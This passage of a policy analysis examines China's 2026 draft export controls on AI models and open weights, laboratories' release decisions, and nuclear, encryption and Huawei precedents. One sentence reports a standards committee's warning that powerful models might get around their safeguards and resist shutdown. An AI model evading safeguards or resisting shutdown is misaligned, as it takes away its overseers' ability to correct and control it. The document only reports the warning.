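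On Webster's reading, Beijing had not yet decided how to balance development and security, though some observers concluded that Xi had chosen openness whatever the risks. Xi set out four views on AI, and the call for openness was only part of the first. The second asked countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and Xi closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster also notes that Xi's phrase about open source goes back to the 2017 AI plan, before today's language models existed, and that Chinese law on generative AI commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security.

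Webster's reading fits the July talks better than the idea that Xi had settled the question, since MOFCOM had been discussing a ban on public release only days before the speech. But Beijing had ten days after the speech to stop Moonshot from uploading K3 and did not.

### What might tip Beijing towards restriction

In an August article, Webster considers why the Chinese government had not restricted open weights and what might lead it to do so. Webster thinks dissidents organising with open models are unlikely to prompt restrictions, though many foreigners expect them to. Chinese internet users have to pass several identity checks, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used a model to reach large numbers of people. Some political controls are also built into the models' weights, as CrowdStrike's tests of R1 showed.

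Cyberattacks on China are a more plausible trigger for a ban. A Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger Chinese systems, and a disaster traced to it could damage the country's reputation, as the Covid pandemic did. Webster gives two reasons why even this might not lead to a quick ban. China already considers itself very vulnerable to American hacking, so officials may see AI as part of an existing problem. Attackers also need skill, computers and a motive, so the government would have to believe that some group had all three and lacked only a better open model.

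A demonstration that AI could help someone design a pathogen might also alarm China's leaders. They could respond by requiring developers to remove dangerous material from training data or to train models to refuse dangerous requests, without banning publication.

Officials may also think they have time. Chinese experts told Webster that if AI systems start behaving in unexpected and dangerous ways, American laboratories will probably find out first, because the leading open Chinese models are about six months behind theirs. Beijing could then block a release or require a specific fix. That warning time shrinks as the gap closes, and it helps only if the Americans disclose what they find.

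Webster cautions that asking why Beijing has not banned open weights assumes that a ban should have been expected, much as American scholars who spent years asking why China had not become a democracy assumed that it should have.

### Announcement 48

On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The proposal, published as MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers 23 AI technologies, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. MOFCOM has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the catalogue belongs to a different part of Chinese law from the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

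Six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The bans would cover software that uses AI to write malicious code and disguise it from defenders, if the software meets set performance levels and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would also cover powerful AI agents used in such systems, models trained on "core data" (information whose leak would gravely threaten the state, the economy or public order), and very accurate tools for detecting faked content in data that crosses China's borders.

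The ban clearly targets tools built to write malicious code, but its wording leaves open whether it also covers general models such as K3, which can attack a simulated network. Jincheng Tongda & Neal expect the answer to depend partly on whether a system is mainly meant for sensitive uses, and advise companies to check a system's actual functions as well as its label. If the ban covered general models with strong attack abilities, developers could not publish them abroad at all.

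Licences would apply to the core technology of any large model that meets at least one of three tests:

- Its training took 10^26 or more arithmetic operations.
- It has 2 trillion or more weights.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a mainstream evaluation or large industry platform.

Core technology includes a model's weights, versions saved during training, source code, design, and methods for training it or running it faster. Companies would also need licences for AI that helps find software flaws, advanced agents, some AI chip designs, the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors, and translation systems for languages spoken in China.

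ChinaTalk (2026), an American newsletter on Chinese technology, found that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the computation test's threshold of 10^26, a figure also used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The largest had used about a fifth as much computation. K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8 had passed the size test's threshold of 2 trillion. The size test covers models that the computation test would miss, because many Chinese laboratories build very large models that use only a small part of their weights for each word. A developer could avoid the size test by stopping just below 2 trillion.

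The ranking test is the broadest, since it can cover overall performance, special skills, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not specify which rankings count. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than DeepSeek's largest, led OpenRouter's usage table in October. Chinese state media often cite OpenRouter, so the model might qualify on usage alone.

### What companies could still do freely

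The announcement does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. In a question-and-answer document republished by the Chinese technology site IT Home, the ministry said that most AI technology could still leave China freely, and that it would not require a licence when foreigners use a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or a small version on their own device. In all but the last case, the weights stay on the developer's computers.

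China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) plans to give an "automatic licence" to companies that make restricted AI technology open source, which would let them export it almost immediately after reporting the export. The same procedure would cover Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad, develop technology jointly with foreigners or take part in writing international standards. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would receive further help with exports for training, shared technology and joint rule-making.

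Two hypothetical models illustrate how the draft would work if MOFCOM adopted it unchanged. The first is a successor to Moonshot's K3 that is the same size, 2.8 trillion weights, and so above the size threshold. The draft would not affect the published K3. The second is a new Alibaba model that appears in no top ten and has 27 billion weights, the size of the one that iApp adapted for Thai.

| What the company does | 2.8 trillion weights | 27 billion weights |
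|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence | No licence |
| Sells access through an API or app | No licence | No licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence | No licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence | No licence |

The ban would cover either model if its developer had trained it on core data. The smaller one could also need a licence if it reached a top ten by usage. A new model has no users at release, so the usage ranking could not cover it then, and its weights would be exempt once they were public. The usage test therefore matters mainly for models that a company sells through an API before publishing the weights, and for related secrets such as training code.

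The ordinary licence would matter most for a model whose weights are unpublished. A foreign bank that wanted a private copy of a closed Chinese model would have to wait for MOFCOM's approval, but if the developer published the weights, the bank could download them.

### Registration, and the draft in December

The licences and bans remained proposals, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the listed technologies. The requirement applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license technology for use abroad or come under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. They must also register exports already under way. On the form, they must state the recipient, destination country, intended use and price.

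ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while still in draft, and thinks Beijing wants data before it settles the rules. It is unclear whether a company must register before posting weights on Hugging Face. Jincheng Tongda & Neal include licences to use model weights among the exports that require registration, and ChinaTalk notes that the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. MOFCOM leaves each exporter to judge whether its technology is on the list.

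Publication continued after the announcement. Four days later, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, open-source software that helps AI models run faster. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites DeepInfer as an example of how vague the draft is. He says it is not a model, but it speeds up a DeepSeek model that might count as world-leading, so it could fall under the licence rule for methods of running such models. ChinaTalk adds that the exemption for published technology gives companies a reason to rush releases out before the rules become final.

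The public could comment until 15 November. Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of the controls and the registration duty was unsettled. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described the additions as proposed, so MOFCOM could still change the thresholds, the automatic licence or the wording of the bans.

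### What the Chinese laboratories published and held back

Alibaba changed course several times. Chinese media described a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to publish weights in full, and managers, who cared more about income from the API. Alibaba later sold the strongest Qwen3.6 model only through its API. With Qwen3.8 it resumed publishing the weights of its largest models, but asked outside companies hosting them for a share of the revenue. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship without publishing the weights.

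Webster attributes the Qwen3.6 decision to Alibaba's desire for cloud customers, which could also explain the latest decision. Caution about the new rules may have played a part, since the latest decision came after the October draft. But the Qwen3.6 decision shows that Alibaba did not need a government proposal to keep a model closed.

Other companies weakened their models' hacking abilities. Tencent did this to Hy4 before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Leaving attack material out of the training data makes misuse harder, according to Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, who called it "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not a perfect one. Few people choose a model for its ability to break into networks, so the companies could keep most of their users. The measure therefore shows some concern about attacks,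 or about the proposed ban, but little willingness to lose users over it.

Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson date the release to August, which would mean Z.ai acted about two months before the draft, though after MOFCOM had called it in for talks. The warnings gave defenders the kind of head start that Landolt and colleagues simulated, but its length is unclear.

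DeepSeek made the most explicit commitment. In a document on its website, which the Bulgarian news site Actualno described around the start of December, the company lists four dangers: cybercrime, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek may withhold a model's weights if the model is at or beyond the frontier in one of these areas, unless an internal analysis documents a margin of safety.

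This is close to the safety-first rule, but DeepSeek controls the details that determine how strict it is. The company sets its own red lines, which it says are based mainly on expert judgement, and checks its own margin of safety. Like rules based on marginal risk, a rule tied to the frontier can also loosen as the frontier advances.

Published safety results had been rare before this. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found them for only 3.6%, or about 31, of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Companies may have run other tests privately. Government bodies were also paying more attention to safety. In September, a Chinese standards committee warned that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist shutdown. In early November, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

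### How American companies compare

The leading American companies also kept their strongest models closed in 2026. This is weak evidence of caution, because Habibi's theory predicts that any leading company that sells access to its models would do the same.

Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview but held it back, giving it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in software. It later made a less capable version for the public. The company gave up sales and influence by restricting the model, although a reputation for caution may attract customers and please regulators.

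Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out the company's position on open weights. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* notes that he does not ask for a ban and regards open models without dangerous abilities as a public good. But he wants tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China, and action against companies that copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Both measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

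A Chinese company may lose more by closing a model. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Z.ai kept its flagship closed until DeepSeek's success with R1 changed its managers' minds. Chinese laboratories are also short of chips for serving customers. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power.

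American law has treated open weights more permissively than the Chinese draft, which would require a licence, even if an automatic one, to publish a restricted model. The Biden administration's rule on AI exports, issued in January 2025, would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect, and Jamestown found in August 2026 that no replacement had appeared. By July 2026, some people in Washington were proposing to ban open models by country of origin, which would restrict what Americans download but not what American companies publish.

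### Has safety set a limit?

Several facts fit the view that Beijing has decided some AI abilities are too dangerous to export. MOFCOM put safety first among its reasons for the draft, warning that "non-state actors" or hostile groups could attack sensitive systems with AI-written malicious code. It also proposed to ban exports of some technology involving disease-causing microbes. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' attack abilities within weeks, and DeepSeek then published conditions for withholding weights. Competitors would have little obvious commercial reason to all weaken their products in the same way.

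But in other respects the draft is poorly suited to safety. Publishing the weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model would need only an automatic licence, while installing the same model for one known foreign bank would need an ordinary one. A regulator worried mainly about misuse would do the reverse, because anyone, including criminals, can use a published model. Most of the tests for a licence measure size or rank instead of harm, and a model could qualify by ranking among the safest in the world. Colville's summary of the AI entries includes nothing on whether a model can help make biological weapons.

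An export ban on attack tools would also not prevent hackers in China from using them against foreign targets, as the China-linked group VAPOR PANDA did. The Chinese government seems most concerned with keeping dangerous tools from people who might use them against China.

Kimi K3's release is the hardest to reconcile with the view that safety comes first. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the hacking tests by AISI and CAISI, and Beijing still let Moonshot publish it. Officials may have judged the added danger small, since K3 remained well behind the best American models and few attackers could run it themselves. If so, the level of danger at which they would have blocked a release in July was higher than K3's, and the October draft may have lowered it.

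### Is Beijing protecting technology and leverage?

The parts of the draft that safety doesn't explain well make more sense as protection for Chinese companies' secrets. Developers that publish weights usually keep their training code, designs and methods for running models faster private. A private installation could expose a model that nobody else has, whereas the developer of a published model has already chosen to share it. The inclusion of solar panels, gene therapies and chip designs also suggests an industrial purpose. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who said the update was necessary to protect national security and prevent the outflow of core technologies.

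In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. The Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed. ChinaTalk argues that under the new system, which includes a registration rule for companies that come under foreign control, a similar sale would need an export licence, so a company could not escape Chinese control by moving its headquarters.

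Beijing may also want something to bargain with. In recent years, MOFCOM has used the catalogue mostly for technologies in which China dominates world production, such as processing rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* suggests that officials are looking for other sources of leverage as other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. Days after the AI proposal, the ministry announced controls on drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredgers.

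However, AI models would be a weaker bargaining tool than tunnel-boring machines, because foreign users already have copies of Qwen and DeepSeek and can turn to other suppliers. MOFCOM would also approve new open-weight releases almost automatically. Leverage would come from what the government might do later. Colville warns that officials could use the licensing system to delay, block or steer the release of China's best open-source AI, even if they begin by approving everything.

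### Are the rules only paperwork?

Officials deny that the draft is a turn away from openness. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* argues that controls and open cooperation are compatible, and emphasises the automatic licence and support for the Global South. The draft's text partly supports this account. MOFCOM discussed barring public release in July, but in October it proposed almost immediate approval instead. It exempted published models and API access, the two ways in which most foreigners use Chinese AI. The ministry also said it had consulted leading companies before writing the draft, which makes it less likely that the exemptions were an oversight.

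The favourable treatment for World AI Cooperation Organization members is the clearest sign of an influence motive, because it depends on which country receives the technology rather than on how dangerous the technology is. Some Chinese academics are open about the benefits they expect. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, argues that countries that receive China's open models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them, which Zhang calls "using technology to carry rules". The ministry has not explained how much easier exports to members would be, and the preference may apply only to training and shared projects. Nothing in the proposal suggests lifting the ban on attack tools for members.

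The effect of the automatic licence will depend largely on how quickly and routinely China grants it. It has no established procedure for granting automatic licences for technology exports. Colville notes that those for imported goods usually take ten working days. A similar wait would hardly matter to a laboratory that publishes a major model every few months. But in 2025 China disrupted the world's supply of rare earths largely by processing ordinary licences slowly, so a routine licensing requirement can become a restriction without any change in the law.

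The view that influence is still the main aim does not easily explain why the government proposed the bans or why DeepSeek said it might withhold weights. It also does not explain why Alibaba kept its flagship closed, unless officials did not want to interfere in a commercial decision. The pursuit of influence seems to have shaped the treatment of ordinary models, while concern about attacks on China shaped the bans. Both considerations would apply to a new open model that exceeds the licence thresholds and is strong at hacking. MOFCOM would have to decide whether to approve it automatically, delay it or apply the ban.

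## Nuclear, encryption and telecoms precedents

Governments had to weigh influence against danger long before AI. From 1953 the United States spread civil nuclear technology that could also help countries build bombs. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption, at some cost to its own software companies. More recently, Chinese companies have built telecoms networks abroad that some governments regard as a spying risk.

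### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

A 1946 law stopped the United States from sharing nuclear technology even with Britain, which had helped develop the first bombs. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs, so secrecy was much less useful. That December, President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a policy under which nuclear powers would help other countries use the technology for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civil sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

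American officials expected influence to make the technology safer. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2022, first published in 2017) quotes a 1957 National Security Council report arguing that American leadership in civil nuclear technology would make other countries readier to accept inspections. A 1974 government study added that dependence on American supplies would help Washington keep its influence over foreign programmes. The Soviet Union also used fuel supplies to control its clients.

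This reasoning failed in India. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Matthew Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, describes how Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India also bought chemical equipment from America and Europe for a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. In 1974, 19 years after Canadian cooperation began, India exploded a nuclear device.

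The suppliers had already accepted some limits under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. After the Indian test they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which asks members to require inspections of what they export. Washington also pressed other suppliers over planned sales of plutonium-separation or uranium-enrichment technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller judges that in every case it at least partly succeeded in stopping the sales or winning stricter safeguards. In 1978 the United States began requiring countries that bought its nuclear exports to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. The suppliers' group adopted that rule only in 1992, 18 years after the test.

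Nuclear suppliers agreed to limit exports only as far as their own interests allowed. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) recounts that in 2004 President George W. Bush proposed a ban on selling enrichment and plutonium-separation technology to states that lacked it, but could not win a consensus. In 2005 he agreed to sell nuclear fuel and reactor parts to India, which had nuclear weapons and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fuhrmann attributes this exception to the US wanting a counterweight to China.

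### What the nuclear studies found

The Indian deal fits a wider pattern. Fuhrmann coded more than 2,000 civil nuclear aid agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and used them to estimate the chance that a supplier would sign one with a particular recipient in a given year. The model predicts about 19 new agreements a year if every pair of countries were military allies and 9 if none were. It predicts 14 if every recipient were an enemy of a superpower and 9 if none were.

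The risk of proliferation did little to deter suppliers. Countries that were seeking nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civil nuclear help, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were slightly less likely to. Suppliers may not have known about some of the weapons programmes. A later article by Fuhrmann, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, also found very little support for the idea that concern about proliferation guided exports. The results for alliances came mostly from the Cold War, and after 1991 allies were no longer more likely to sign agreements.

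Fuhrmann also tested whether the help spread weapons, using a model in which each agreement multiplies a country's yearly risk of starting a weapons programme:

risk = baseline × e^(0.106 × number of agreements)

Each additional agreement raises the risk by about 11%. Argentina had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, the year its weapons programme began according to one of the dissertation's sources. The eight extra agreements multiply its estimated risk by about 2.3 (e^0.848). The dissertation gives a smaller increase of 88% because it adds the eight 11% rises instead of compounding them.

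These estimates rest on few events. By the same source's dates, only 13 countries began weapons programmes after 1950, and some of the results are significant only at the 10% level. A long-running rivalry with another state raised the risk far more, by 868%. Countries that want a bomb may also seek civil help, which would reverse cause and effect, but the link remained in a model that estimated both directions together. The published version, Fuhrmann (2009), *Spreading Temptation*, concludes that even training scientists raises the risk, especially in countries that face security threats. Four scholars replied the next year in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Correspondence*.

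Miller's challenge uses a different measure, the presence of nuclear power stations. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a station running or under construction began weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% for other countries. The higher rate comes from only about four programmes. The difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for wealth and industry, although Miller accepts that such rare events make an effect hard to detect.

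Miller explains the weak link by noting that foreign intelligence agencies watch power stations and that sanctions could stop their fuel. Only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. But more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power and never started building a station. They could gain training and equipment without depending on imported fuel, so both studies may be right. A downloaded model needs no fuel, so it is more like the training than the power station.

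Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, studied a much smaller group of transfers, about a dozen cases in which a state helped another design a weapon, supplied bomb material or helped build the plants that make it. The supplier's strategic position explained these cases better than money did. Kroenig argues that nuclear weapons threaten strong states most, because a strong state loses the freedom to use force against a country that acquires them. A weaker state has less to lose and may gain if its enemy has a new nuclear rival. For example, France helped Israel from 1959 to 1965, when both opposed Egypt.

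The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) finds that the theory fits France well but Pakistan poorly. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and it is unclear how far the state directed it. Wellerstein objects that a model treating each state as a single actor cannot show whose strategy the sales served. The same problem arises when a company publishes weights and officials later praise it.

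Kroenig's theory implies that countries become more careful as their power grows. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets* suggests this may be one reason China's sensitive nuclear exports have declined. Applied to AI, the theory would predict that Beijing will become more cautious as Chinese companies and networks abroad give attackers more targets.

### Encryption exports

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption on security grounds, but eventually relaxed the restrictions. It classed the technology, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, as a munition because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. For much of the decade, companies could easily export only software with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles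 that number. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a 40-bit key that protected a Netscape browser session, using spare time on his laboratory's computers. Breaking one of the 128-bit keys that Netscape sold to Americans the same way would have taken about 3 × 10^26 times as long.

The rules did not keep strong encryption from foreigners. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP spread abroad from 1991, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which readers could legally export and scan back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American software companies, with allies in Congress, argued that they were losing customers for no gain in security. In January 2000 the government allowed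 exports of most commercial encryption, with keys of any length, after a one-time review. It also lifted most restrictions on published source code, much as China's 2026 draft exempts technology that is already public.

The companies argued that exports added little marginal risk, and this argument was strong because foreign products were as good as American ones. It is weaker for an AI model that no rival can match. Strong encryption also protects its users, and online shops and banks needed it, so the government lost some intelligence by relaxing the restriction but gained security elsewhere. The restriction was still doing harm in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted the old export-grade keys, which attackers could exploit.

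### Huawei and the Digital Silk Road

Huawei's networks are one test of whether exported technology brings political influence. China's Digital Silk Road, the technology side of its Belt and Road investment programme, covers telecoms networks, undersea cables and data centres. *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) cites estimates that Chinese digital products cost up to 30 to 40% less than foreign ones. Huawei and other companies have received tens of billions of dollars in state support, and Chinese state banks lend to borrowers whom Western lenders avoid.

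Lu and Winter-Levy argue that the first supplier of a country's cloud and AI systems will be hard to replace and will gain a say in the country's rules. They want the United States to compete for that position and to ask for commitments in return, such as matching export controls and removing Chinese equipment from sensitive networks. They do not test whether exports have produced influence, and one of their examples is evidence against it. Huawei helped build Indonesia's telecoms networks and undersea cables, yet Indonesia still prefers the United States as a security partner.

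Statistical work on trade comes closer to a test. The political scientists Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps studied African and Latin American countries from 1992 to 2006 and found that those trading more with China tended to vote more like it at the United Nations. Their measure covers all trade, including oil and soybeans, so it cannot isolate the effect of a telecoms network. Any study of Huawei would also have to account for the pattern Fuhrmann found in nuclear exports. If China favours friendly governments, countries with Huawei networks would vote with China more often even if the networks changed nothing. A fair test would compare how each country's votes changed after it bought Huawei equipment with how votes changed over the same period in similar countries that chose Ericsson or Nokia.

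Decisions in standards bodies give only hints about whether equipment sales bring political influence. In 2016 the industry group that writes mobile standards adopted a coding method that Huawei had championed for one part of 5G and a rival method for another. Companies made that choice, so it reflects Huawei's research and its allies in the industry more than its sales to governments. In 2022 governments elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to lead the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. She beat Rashid Ismailov, a Russian who had once worked for Huawei, by 139 votes to 25. Huawei sells in more than 170 countries, so many of them must have voted for her. But the vote is a weak test of Huawei's influence, because Russia had invaded Ukraine that year and China had no candidate.

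Some customers have left Huawei. In 2020 Britain ordered its operators to remove the company's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, after American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips. Ministers expected this and earlier restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. A poorer country that had borrowed from China to build its network would find it much harder to switch suppliers.

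### How open weights differ

| | Civil nuclear help | Encryption in the 1990s | Huawei networks | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the supplier know each user? | Yes | Often not | Yes | No |
| What must the user keep buying? | Fuel and parts | Nothing | Parts and updates | Nothing, unless it wants the next version |
| Can inspectors see how people use it? | Yes, at declared sites | No | Partly | No |
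| Who decides to supply it? | Governments | Companies, under export rules | Companies, with state finance | Companies, within limits set by the state |

Open weights have most in common with encryption software, which the United States failed to contain, because copies of both are free and nobody can recall them. A nuclear supplier could help its allies and refuse its enemies, but a company that posts weights online gives them to everyone. China could therefore reward friendly countries only with additional support, such as the export help in its 2026 draft.

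Open models could also cause harm much sooner than nuclear exports did. India needed 19 years, a reactor and a chemical plant to carry out its nuclear test, and in Fuhrmann's data an industrial base was by far the strongest predictor of success in building a bomb. The slow build-up gave suppliers time to notice a weapons programme and apply pressure. The VAPOR PANDA hackers, who used DeepSeek, reached targets around the world in less than two weeks. An accident with an open model might therefore bring a faster political response than India's test did, but the response could apply only to models released afterwards.

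### What three cases can predict

The nuclear and encryption cases suggest that governments will keep favouring influence or market share until a visible accident changes their minds or the main suppliers agree on limits. For AI, Washington and Beijing would both have to agree, and then so would the companies in other countries that could publish a comparable model. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World* expects American rivalry with Russia and China to impede cooperation even on nuclear weapons, where cooperation is decades old. But the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when they both joined the suppliers' group.

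Three cases are a very weak basis for a forecast. Even if they were a random sample and influence had clearly won in all of them, the result would be consistent with a true rate from about 29% to 100%. The actual cases are less clear. Nuclear suppliers tightened their rules in stages, partly before the Indian test. Encryption rules loosened without any accident. The restrictions on Huawei came mainly from buyers and the United States, while China kept exporting.

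These technologies are also not a random sample, since they are well known partly because countries exported them. A list of technologies that governments kept at home would make caution look more common. In a recent counterexample, the United States has limited chip sales to China since 2022 for security reasons, despite losing sales and giving Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei.
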